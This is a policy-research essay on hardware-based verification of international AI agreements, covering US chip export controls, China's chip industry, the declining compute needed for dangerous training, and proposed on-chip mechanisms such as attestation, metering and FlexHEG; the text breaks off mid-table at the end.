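US policy may partly determine how fast China's chip industry grows. The US government can decide who gets Nvidia's chips, or require new features in them, because buyers have few alternatives. But bans and unwanted features both make buyers look for alternatives. If they find them, the concentration of chip supply that makes chip-based verification feasible will end sooner.

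In theory, a Chinese cloud company that can't buy Nvidia's chips, or doesn't trust them, would order Huawei's instead. The money would help pay for Huawei's next design and its suppliers' next factory. Engineers would get better at making chips by making more of them, and customers would report faults. The Chinese government, alarmed at depending on a rival, would add subsidies. Huawei's next chip would then be better, and would also attract buyers who could have bought Nvidia's.

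Export controls could fail to speed up a rival chip industry for several reasons. New orders don't produce more chips if the factories are already full. Subsidies that the Chinese government had already planned aren't a response to the controls. And Huawei may satisfy Chinese buyers, who have little choice, without winning customers elsewhere.

### Washington's controls and Beijing's response

In October 2022 the US government banned the sale of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations. The same rules restricted the equipment and software for making such chips, as Sastry and colleagues describe. The government updated the rules a year later.

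In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended export controls to most of the world. According to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), close allies faced almost no limits, while China and Russia remained under the existing ban. Most other countries could each import up to 50,000 H100-equivalents from 2025 to 2027, or twice that if they signed an agreement with Washington. President Trump scrapped the rule in May 2025, the month it was due to take effect.

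Trump also changed course on China. In 2025 his administration first restricted and then allowed sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In December it agreed to sales of the H200, which was about 30% more powerful than Huawei's best chip, according to *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025). The H200s had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. Officials hoped Nvidia would take customers from Huawei, depriving it of revenue and experience.

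Beijing limited the imports itself. Phillips-Robins cites a *Financial Times* report, published one day after Trump announced the sales, that China's security ministry might make buyers explain why Huawei's products were inadequate. By July 2026 Washington had licensed more Chinese buyers, but Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports so far were "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first approved deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Beijing granted import licences case by case. The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

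Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) puts Nvidia's licensed sales to China in its third quarter at $2.4 billion. If the chips cost $30,000 each, Nvidia sold about 80,000, roughly a third of what Huawei makes in an average quarter. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's acting chief executive, said the company would no longer sell H200s in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). A day earlier, the Commerce Department had announced a rule on remote access, because Chinese companies could avoid the controls by renting computing power in other countries.

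Jensen Huang, who had by then returned as Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were still reaching China illegally (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

### Would buyers reject chips with compulsory features?

A compulsory feature leaves the chip on sale but may make people less willing to buy it. The closest thing to a test of this is the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the original draft of May 2025, which would have required exporters of high-performance AI chips to add location verification within 180 days. The government would then have studied stronger features, such as tamper protection or limits on performance, and could have made them compulsory within two years.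 The draft did not require a kill switch for disabling chips remotely.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism could be a periodic audit at the buyer's site or a signal from the chip that gives its location in reply to a ping. A buyer has less reason to fear an auditor's visit than a feature hidden in the chip, so the department's choice would largely determine how many customers the Act deterred. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, and predictable audits would give smugglers time to move the evidence.

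The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. In July its supporters expected the Senate to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. An amendment by Huizenga (2026), a Michigan congressman, would begin with an assessment of possible mechanisms and incentives for the industry to adopt them. In mid-November lawmakers were still considering whether to include the Act in the defence bill, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

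The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The direct costs look small. CSIS estimates that the firmware update for location checks would cost under $1 million, and that the 100 to 500 servers carrying out the checks would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year. Chip companies have more to lose from customers no longer trusting their chips than from these direct costs.

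CSIS warns that buyers may turn to suppliers whose chips lack American compliance features, and gives two precedents. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter jet partly because they worried that the US could control it through its software. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency backed the Clipper chip, an encryption device with keys that the government could obtain, and European and Asian firms responded by selling alternatives.

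But those buyers had alternatives. The countries that CSIS suggests could benefit, such as France, Germany and Israel, have no chip producer comparable to the American designers or Huawei. Most foreign buyers would probably accept a location check in 2027 because they could not get enough chips elsewhere. By 2035 they might have other options, which would make the warning much more convincing.

China has shown how suspicion can affect sales even when no chip feature is compulsory. In July 2025, weeks after Washington allowed H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the chip. It cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal their location or be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied there was a backdoor, and in August its chief security officer argued publicly that chips should not have kill switches. The regulator may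 have been worried about security, but its complaint also helped Huawei, so the episode is weak evidence of how a neutral buyer would react.

### Did the controls cause China's push for self-sufficiency?

China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. The government created a national chip investment fund in 2014, and Phillips-Robins stresses that the policy "long predates" American limits on AI chips. People who make this argument think the controls on chipmaking tools have slowed China down. SMIC, for example, still can't buy EUV machines. Phillips-Robins also supports a proposal to stop all sales to China of immersion lithography machines, an older type that China can still buy for many of its factories.

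Export controls can speed up an industrial policy that predates them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites an estimate that export restrictions would cost Nvidia $8 billion in sales in one quarter. Some of that demand would have been available to Chinese suppliers. CSIS says Beijing used earlier controls to justify large investments in Biren and Moore Threads, two Chinese chip designers.

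Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, found that US export controls had separated American and Chinese supply chains more broadly than the rules required. Affected American suppliers were less likely to take on new Chinese customers, even ones the controls did not target, probably because they feared those customers would pass the technology on. Chinese buyers therefore had reason to look for other suppliers even when their purchases were legal. The study covers many kinds of technology, so it doesn't show how large the effect was for AI chips.

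Huang has argued for years that the United States should not give up the Chinese market. The H200 sales are the best evidence so far on whether lifting a ban would reduce demand for Huawei's chips, and they suggest it would have little effect, since China restricted the imports even after the United States had approved them. However, the earlier controls may be part of the reason for those restrictions. Since 2022 Chinese officials have had good reason to doubt that American supply would last, and it stopped again within months. Lifting a ban may not restore demand if Chinese buyers expect another one.

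More demand also does little to raise Huawei's output while the company can't fill its existing orders. Chinese developers consistently say they can't get enough AI chips, and Huawei's output depends heavily on memory supply and the yield of SMIC's fabs. Over several years, revenue from that demand could pay for memory plants and better manufacturing, so any acceleration might not be visible until the early 2030s.

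A ban on chip sales increases demand for Chinese chips, while a ban on chipmaking tools limits how many China can make. A tool ban also gives Chinese toolmakers guaranteed customers, but they have further to catch up than Chinese chipmakers do. Tool controls depend on allies, and the Carnegie Endowment warned that extreme American restrictions on chip sales could lead Japan and the Netherlands to relax their tool controls. If that happened, China could catch up quickly.

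Some of the evidence that export controls backfire concerns software rather than chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese developers have adapted to scarce hardware, citing DeepSeek's efficient models as an example. More efficient models would also make verification harder, but that could happen even if Huawei's chips never improved.

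### When can stricter controls backfire?

Yoon and colleagues study this problem with a game-theoretic model in *Export Controls and Strategic Adaptation in Global Supply Chains* (2026). As Ansari summarises it, a government chooses how strict its controls are and how to enforce them, and its own firms bear the cost of complying. The rival country can evade the controls or develop the technology itself. Controls that are too lenient lead to persistent evasion, while overly strict ones can speed up the rival's innovation. The most effective controls combine carefully judged enforcement with compliance costs that firms can manage.

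A simple example with invented numbers shows why stricter isn't always better. Let $K$ be the yearly cost to a country of building its own chip industry, and $L$ its yearly loss from going without foreign chips. It builds the industry if

$$L > K$$

Suppose $K$ is $50 billion. Moderate controls that cost the rival country $30 billion a year would not make building its own chip industry worthwhile, but strict controls that cost it $80 billion a year would. A government that imposed the strict controls would deny its rival more chips at first, but would then face a competitor it could no longer influence.

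The example assumes that the country has not yet decided whether to build its own chip industry. If China has been committed to building one since 2014, for military reasons or out of pride, it will pay $K$ whatever Washington does. Stricter controls could then change only how fast the industry grows. Yoon and colleagues' model also shows only that controls can be too strict. Determining whether the controls since 2022 have been too strict requires data on Chinese investment and production.

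Export controls and verification also have different goals. An export ban could leave China with much less computing power, as its supporters want, but still make verification harder if more of China's chips came from factories that inspectors couldn't visit.

### Telling the two accounts apart

The end of H200 sales can help researchers test whether losing access to Nvidia drives Chinese chip production. If it does, companies should respond by ordering more memory plants and chip factories than they had planned before November 2026. If production instead keeps following the old plans and the supply of tools, the ban probably made little difference. Huawei's sales alone won't settle the question, because they could rise simply as more memory becomes available.

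Buyers in other countries offer a better test of compulsory features, since most of their governments aren't trying to replace American chips entirely. A small test is already starting. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia is requiring some cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of its chips for American audits. If those companies switch suppliers while similar companies without the requirement stay with Nvidia, CSIS's warning will look much stronger. If they keep buying from Nvidia, the warning may still prove right once a good alternative exists.

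The answer affects how soon governments should mandate verification features. Suppose a mandate brings the end of concentrated chipmaking forward by $\Delta$ years. With $T_R$ for research, $T_D$ for deployment and $W$ for the remaining window, the earlier condition becomes, leaving out negotiation,

$$T_R + T_D < W - \Delta$$

On Ansari's estimates, work that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. That leaves one to three and a half years before his optimistic closing date of 2036. A mandate that shortened the window by more than that would defeat its own purpose. Under his pessimistic date of 2032, there is no time to spare even if $\Delta$ is zero.

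If $\Delta$ is large, engineers should develop the features now, but governments should avoid forcing them on foreign buyers until those buyers have had a chance to examine them. A mandate could begin with chips used in the United States, unlike the Chip Security Act, which covers exports. American companies own most of the world's AI chips, so a domestic rule could cover a large share without giving foreign customers a reason to buy elsewhere. Inspections and equipment outside the chip would also be safer.

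If China's chip industry would grow at the same speed with or without compulsory chip features, delaying the requirement has no benefit and leaves the world with more chips that lack the features. Governments would then do better to require the features as soon as they work, and to keep the controls on chipmaking tools, which give them more time.

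## What happens to verification when training needs less compute?

Dangerous training could escape detection if it came to need only a few hundred chips, even if TSMC still made nearly every AI chip and inspectors registered each one at the factory. Inspectors would then have to monitor every university and mid-sized company that owned that many chips.

### From thresholds to chips

The number of chips needed to violate an agreement depends on its compute limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training runs above a stated size: the treaty by Scher and colleagues, the Compute Pause Button of Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). In a real training run, an H100 does about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, some 40% of its top speed. At that rate it does $3.5 \times 10^{21}$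 operations in 100 days, and dividing each limit by this figure gives the number of H100s needed to reach it in that time.

| Proposal | Bans runs above (FLOP) | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | $10^{24}$ | 290 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | $10^{25}$ | 2,900 |
| Miotti and colleagues | $10^{27}$ | 290,000 |
| Aguirre | $10^{27}$ | 290,000 |

The strictest limit corresponds to 37 of Nvidia's eight-chip servers. The loosest corresponds to about a fifth of the largest known AI data centre, which has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

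A violator could train on fewer chips for longer, so three of the proposals also restrict clusters directly. Scher and colleagues limit unmonitored clusters to 16 H100s, which would take about five years to reach $10^{24}$ operations. Miotti and colleagues cap a cluster's speed at $10^{19}$ operations a second, and Aguirre caps it at $10^{20}$. A cluster running at full speed would take more than three years to reach $10^{27}$ operations under the first cap, but less than four months under the second.

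### How fast does the requirement fall?

Suppose the compute needed for some fixed ability falls by a factor $r$ each year. A task that takes $N_0$ chips today will take only $N_1$ after

$$t = \frac{\ln(N_0/N_1)}{\ln r}$$

years, for a run of the same length on the same kind of chip. With $r = 3$, going from 100,000 chips to 10,000 takes about 2.1 years.

For years the standard figure was threefold a year, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues on language models released up to 2023. In February 2026, Ho gave a much higher best guess of about tenfold a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, the drop from 100,000 chips to 10,000 takes one year.

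| Yearly fall | 100,000 chips to 10,000 | 100,000 chips to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 years | 12.6 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 8.0 years |
| 10× | 1.0 year | 3.8 years |
| 50× | 0.6 years | 2.2 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten's rough detection limit is 10,000 H100s, and Scher and colleagues' monitoring limit is 16. Money is even less of an obstacle than the table suggests, because a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. Combined with a tenfold annual fall in the compute needed for a fixed ability, this makes the required hardware about 15 times cheaper each year.

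Estimates of how fast training compute requirements fall vary widely because the data are poor. One method is to find the least compute used to reach a given level of ability and measure how quickly that minimum falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) did this for models from 2023 to 2025. The median across ability levels was a 16-fold reduction a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold, though its author expected about 20-fold for the following year. Each trend line is fitted to only a handful of models, which can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is a 240-million-fold reduction.

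The other method fits a statistical model to compute, ability and time, and its results depend heavily on the assumptions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a sixfold yearly efficiency gain with its main model, twentyfold with an alternative, and about tenfold by comparing individual models directly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and this simple comparison implies a lower figure of two- to fivefold a year.

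A tenfold reduction in training compute is a reasonable planning figure, but a threefold or thirtyfold reduction would not be surprising. Even at the slow end of Ho's range, the compute requirement falls tenfold in less time than Ansari estimates it would take to develop and deploy on-chip mechanisms.

### Better algorithms and better data

The compute needed for training may not keep falling this fast for small clusters. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks much of the improvement came from better training data, and much of the rest from a few changes that help more as runs get bigger.

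*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) has the best evidence for the second explanation. Its experiments compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. Extending the trend to $10^{23}$ operations gives a more than 20,000-fold gain. On this account, most measured progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes whose benefits grew with scale, and companies benefited because they kept building bigger clusters.

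If that is right, a cheat with 290 chips gains less from a new method than a company with 290,000. An agreement that stopped training runs from growing would also slow the fall in compute requirements, even without restricting research. But the experiments stopped at $10^{18}$ operations, so the result for large runs depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also didn't test improvements in data. Ho points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. Having few chips probably slows a cheat somewhat, but the effect is too uncertain for a treaty to rely on.

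*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an end point at which a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Compute-based governance would then probably be infeasible. At the tenfold annual rate, training that now takes 100,000 H100s would take one H100 in five years. But that assumes the same rate at every scale, which the transformer experiments call into question.

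### Copying a stronger model

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. It saves compute because the hardest part of the learning was already done when the larger model was trained. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 40% fewer weights and about 3% of the training compute.

Compute thresholds work badly for distillation because only the student's training is usually counted. If the same saving applied to a teacher trained with $10^{25}$ operations, the student would need $3 \times 10^{23}$. That is below the limits in all four bans, and fewer than 90 H100s could do it in 100 days. Scher and colleagues' treaty would at least require the training to be monitored, since its monitoring threshold is $10^{22}$ operations.

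However, distillation only reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing model's abilities. It does not by itself produce new ones, so if governments act before anyone trains a dangerous model, a cheat has nothing dangerous to copy. If they act later, the model's outputs need guarding as well as its weights.

This also limits what the measured rates can show. They describe how much less compute a later developer needs to match an ability that someone has already demonstrated, and the methods may include distillation. A secret project trying to build something nobody has built can't count on the same reduction. A treaty against superintelligence might therefore have more time than the table implies, unless someone legally builds it first.

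### More computation at inference

Developers can also improve a model's results without retraining it by letting it work longer on each answer. Reasoning models do this by writing out long intermediate steps. Ho and Arden Berg estimate that early reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics tests as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training compute would have. A model trained legally with $10^{24}$ operations might then perform like one trained with $10^{25}$, and an inspector checking only the size of training runs would miss the improvement.

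The extra computation has to run somewhere, and every answer requires it. Barnett suggests that if dangerous results need a lot of inference, only large clusters may be able to produce them, and inspectors would already be watching those. This safeguard weakens as inference becomes more efficient. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that the inference compute needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, falls by 1.17 log points a year, or a factor of $e^{1.17} \approx 3.2$, after removing the gains from better hardware. At that rate, a task that needs ten times the computation a small cluster can supply would fit on that cluster in about two years.

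The estimate relies on the prices of a few openly available models over a short period. When Tadepalli pools it with three estimates from training, the rate drops to about 2.5-fold, which would extend the two years to two and a half. Either way, inference costs protect an agreement only briefly. After that, inspectors would have to control inference as well as training.

### Training across distant sites

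Low-communication training uses about the same total compute but lets a developer spread it across separate sites. In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates after every step, so they need very fast links. With the newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their changes.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link several data centres from communities that pool hardware over the internet. Companies have linked data centres for some time. Google, for example, trained Gemini Ultra in multiple data centres joined by its own network (Scher and Thiergart, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). Inspectors can still find such sites because each one is big.

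*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest training run over ordinary internet connections as of its publication in March 2026. The run trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text), and anyone with suitable hardware could join. Each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, equivalent to roughly 18 H100s. Participants trained their own copies of the model for 30 steps at a time and calculated how much each parameter had changed. They then sent only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096, rounded to two bits each, and carried the remainder over to the next round. This compressed the updates more than 146 times, so each participant uploaded about 2 gigabytes per round instead of 288.

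A standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token gives $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations for the whole run. That is about half of Scher and colleagues' limit and about a two-thousandth of $10^{27}$. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, but did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. Llama 2 came out in 2023, so training over the internet was producing models about three years behind the companies' own.

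Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that the compute used in decentralized training runs is growing around 20-fold a year. But Covenant-72B used about eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1, a similar project from late 2024, which implies growth closer to fivefold a year. Starting from Covenant-72B's compute, decentralized runs would reach $10^{27}$ FLOP in late 2028 at the faster rate and around 2031 at the slower one. Epoch AI considers frontier-scale decentralized runs technically feasible but doubts that their developers will gather enough chips for one this decade.

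That doubt concerns volunteers and start-ups. A government breaking a treaty might already own the chips and only need to hide them. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run on 100,000 H100s split between 20 sites of 5,000. They think a state could easily afford a 30% cost penalty for splitting it. Legitimate developers have less reason to split their runs, and in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI expects them to build multi-gigawatt sites first. The absence of scattered frontier runs today is therefore little evidence of what a cheating government would do under a ban.

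Barnett lists some possible countermeasures. Inspectors could limit the memory in unmonitored clusters, which would help against runs like Covenant's because every site has to hold a full copy of the model. They could lower the size at which monitoring starts, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, although a competent state might disguise it. Covenant's sites were only just large enough for a 16-chip limit to cover them.

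### Does a growing frontier solve the problem?

The best reply is that frontier runs keep growing, as Sastry and colleagues expected, and that their developers benefit from the same efficiencies. Scher and Thiergart call this the "performance effect". According to Epoch AI's trend figures, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If a frontier run takes 100,000 H100s today, two more years of that growth would bring it to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, while a tenfold yearly fall in the compute needed for today's ability would bring that down to 1,000. The newest models would be easier to detect than today's, even as older abilities spread to anyone with a server room.

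Whether this helps depends on what the agreement restricts. Let $A(t)$ be the efficiency of the best available methods and $C$ the compute in a run, so that ability depends on $A(t) \times C$. A cheat with the same methods can overtake lawful developers only if

$$A(t) \times C_{\text{cheat}} > A(t) \times C_{\text{lawful}}$$

and $A(t)$ cancels out. Better algorithms don't make overtaking any easier to hide, because the cheat still needs more compute than the biggest lawful run. This saves agreements about the leading models of the day, such as a duty to report the largest runs or test the resulting models. It could also save a negotiated slowdown in which lawful runs keep growing, only less quickly.

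Breaking a ban on a fixed level of ability $E$ takes less compute every year, because a cheat needs only $C_{\text{cheat}} > E/A(t)$ and $A(t)$ keeps growing. Lawful developers can't stay ahead by building bigger models, since the ban applies to them too. The treaty by Scher and colleagues is a ban of this type, which is why it combines a very low threshold with restrictions on research.

Better algorithms only partly weaken a ban on training runs above a fixed number of operations. A run of $10^{27}$ operations gets no harder to find, unless the developer scatters it across locations, but the runs just under the limit become more capable every year. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$ to keep up with the frontier. Barnett wants thresholds to come down as dangerous models need less compute to train. Both can be right, because the EU's rules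 target the most capable models, while Barnett wants to keep a dangerous ability out of reach. If the compute needed to train a given model fell tenfold each year, a limit of $10^{27}$ would have to drop to $10^{24}$ within three years to keep excluding the same models.

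## How long would it take to build verification into new chips?

Training requirements may fall tenfold in a year or two, and chipmakers can't redesign a chip that fast. The time it takes to add a verification feature depends mainly on whether it's built into firmware or circuits. A firmware update can reach customers in weeks, but new circuits can only be added in a new generation of chips, and it then takes several more years for those chips to outnumber the old ones.

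### From design to data centre

The design stage ends with tape-out, when the designer sends the finished layout to the fab. The fab makes masks, the stencils that lithography machines use to print each layer, and produces a small first batch of chips. Engineers test these chips and often find faults, some of which require new masks and another batch. Volume production comes after that.

The times below are rough figures for leading-edge chips.

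| Stage | Time | Last chance to change |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and circuit design | 18 months to 3 years | Circuits on the die |
| First chips, testing and corrections | 6 to 12 months | Small faults in the die |
| Wafer fabrication | 3 to 5 months | Parts inside the package |
| Packaging and testing | 1 to 2 months | Parts on the circuit board |
| Server assembly | 1 to 2 months | Racks, cables and power equipment |
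| Delivery and installation | 1 to 3 months | Nothing physical, but firmware can still change |

If each stage began only when the last one ended, the process would take two and a half to five years. Companies save some time by designing boards and servers while the fab is working on the chips.

People in the industry roughly estimate that a change to the die takes more than two years. Adding a small microcontroller to the board may take only a few months, but changing the memory configuration depends on memory makers, who have little supply to spare. They expect a firmware change to take a few weeks at best, and more realistically one to two months. Factories make each generation of chips for years, so a feature that misses the first chips can sometimes be added to later ones.

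### Rubin and Feynman

It is too late to change the die of Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Nvidia has yet to make most Rubin chips, so most could still get new firmware.

Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, mentions a rumour that Nvidia's Kyber racks would slip from 2027 to 2028. Huang did not address it. That delay would give engineers more time to change the rack, but not the chip.

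Supply-chain sources expect the next generation, Feynman, in the second half of 2028, on TSMC's A16 process, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英伟达加速推进下代芯片架构* (2026). TSMC now plans to have the capacity to stack chips from 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, up from a target of 20,000 for the end of 2026, partly because Feynman's production date is now earlier.

If a die change takes more than two years, the deadline for changing a chip that ships in late 2028 was in 2026. Feynman's first chips will therefore have new verification circuits only if Nvidia has already added them. Nvidia has recently introduced a new design every one to two years, so a circuit started now would probably first ship between late 2029 and late 2030. A revised Feynman might include it a little sooner. Other designers that use TSMC have similar schedules.

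Changes to Feynman's board are still possible. One idea, building on Shavit's scheme, is to add a microcontroller that hashes every set of weights sent to the chip. A chip that only runs finished models should receive a few thousand different sets at most, whereas training constantly produces new weights. But an AI chip has its memory in the same package, so it can update weights there without sending them across the board. The microcontroller would also have to monitor the traffic between chips, or make each chip report what is in its memory.

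### Counting operations

The most direct on-chip mechanism is a meter that counts a chip's operations and can stop the chip when an allowance runs out. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Adapting them would be the cheapest option, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari considers this design the weakest against a determined cheat, and would use it for domestic rules, where the cloud companies cooperate.

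A design by the engineer James Petrie puts thousands of small security blocks across the die. Each block disables a piece of logic the chip needs unless the owner keeps supplying freshly signed licences. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand of them would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Adding them would still involve the full delay of more than two years, because they are circuits on the die.

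Chips with meters also have to combine their counts into a total for each model, without counting the same work twice when they pass results back and forth. Otherwise, a training run on 10,000 chips would show up only as 10,000 modest counts.

Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D". On his four-point scale this means that the idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

### Signed reports from the chip

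Attestation lets a remote verifier check a chip's identity and firmware. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip, which later uses the key to sign a hash of its firmware. The verifier checks the signature to confirm that the chip is genuine, then compares the hash with that of the approved firmware.

This doesn't show what the chip computed. To verify a training run, approved software inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner can't alter, has to record the chip's computations, and the chip then has to sign the record. Without seeing the data or the weights, the verifier could learn, for example, that the run stayed under a compute threshold.

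Ansari rates basic attestation as near-term because companies already sell it. He classes workload attestation as "requires R&D", along with any attestation that must withstand a state with physical access to the chip. One of his reasons was that the protected mode on AI chips did not yet support work spread over several chips. That limit seems to be loosening, since Intel's documentation for its Trust Authority service lists multi-chip attestation for both the H100 and the newer B200. But a frontier run uses thousands of chips, and nobody has shown attestation for a cluster that large.

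### A second processor as a guard

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious design called FlexHEG. It adds a separate guarantee processor and seals it in an enclosure with the AI chip. All data and instructions going in or out pass through this processor, which can record, encrypt or block them. If somebody breaks into the enclosure, the device wipes its secrets and destroys the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

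The parties to an agreement could change the rules after installation. The guarantee processor would accept new firmware only if enough of them had signed it, say five out of seven governments. It might require an update every three months and stop the AI chip if none came. Owners could always go back to a permanently approved version that only limits cluster size, which would keep the signatories from imposing ever harsher rules.

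FlexHEG could also help an owner account for all of a chip's computation, as Baker and colleagues would require. Because the guarantee processor is separate, engineers could develop it without redesigning the AI chip, and could perhaps fit it to existing servers.

Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version would work, but expected the research to take several years. They did not know how secure it would be or how much it would slow the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a later technical report on the design, still leaves the enclosure and a trustworthy processor to future projects. Ansari also rates FlexHEG as "requires R&D".

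### The gap between need and readiness

Metering, FlexHEG, hardware off-switches and cryptographic proof of training are all immature, but Ansari thinks a treaty would need them most. Domestic regulators can manage with cloud companies' records and customer checks, which already exist.

But his list for a treaty also includes physical inspections, which he considers ready now, and controls on the chip supply chain, parts of which are already in force. So the gap is in the hardware features, not in treaty verification as a whole. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and he took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private.

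### What companies have built so far

Nvidia's location software is the closest thing to a finished product. It estimates where a chip is from the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet services can, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. The stronger versions of this method rely on the speed of light. If a chip's signed reply takes $t$ seconds to come back, the chip can be no farther away than

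$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A cheat can delay the reply and make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without extracting its key and answering from somewhere else.

The location feature is part of the software that became Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud companies to use. For everyone else it is free and optional. The customer installs a small open-source program that reports on the chips' power, temperature and use, and on the links between them. Every day or on demand, Nvidia checks signed evidence from the chips against reference values for its firmware. These checks work on Blackwell and Rubin chips, but on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the program can only monitor.

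An inspector would want much of this, and Nvidia delivered it without waiting for new chips. But Nvidia built the service for customers who want their machines to run well. A government hiding a training run could decline to install it, and a rival government would have to trust Nvidia's keys and servers. The service also doesn't report what a chip is computing.

FlexHEG is much further from use. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues were building a demonstration unit from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend the unit to meet their own security requirements. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecast from early 2026, reports a successful demonstration in November 2024 and about $4 million in funding for FlexHEG projects, but no projects still active at the time of writing. The work is expensive and has few paying customers. Two start-ups,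 Tamper Sec and Earendil, were still developing physical protection for AI servers.

### Working out the dates

Ansari's total of 5.5 to 8 years, including four for deployment, is based on *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) by Aarne, Fist and Withers of CNAS, a Washington think tank. They observed that leading chips already had much of what on-chip verification requires. They thought the main task, protecting those features against people with physical access to the hardware, would take 18 months to four years.

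If the work had started when the report came out in January 2024, it would finish between mid-2029 and early 2032. If it starts in December 2026, it finishes between mid-2032 and late 2034.

The later dates are probably more accurate, because the estimate assumes a serious effort by leading chip companies, and *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* points out that they have not led the work on tamper protection so far. Some of the work has been done since 2024, though, as Nvidia's attestation service shows. Nvidia's schedule leads to similar dates, since a circuit that first ships between late 2029 and late 2030 would be widespread four years later, between late 2033 and late 2034.

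Other estimates differ a lot, partly because they assume different levels of security.

| Source | What it covers | Total time | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
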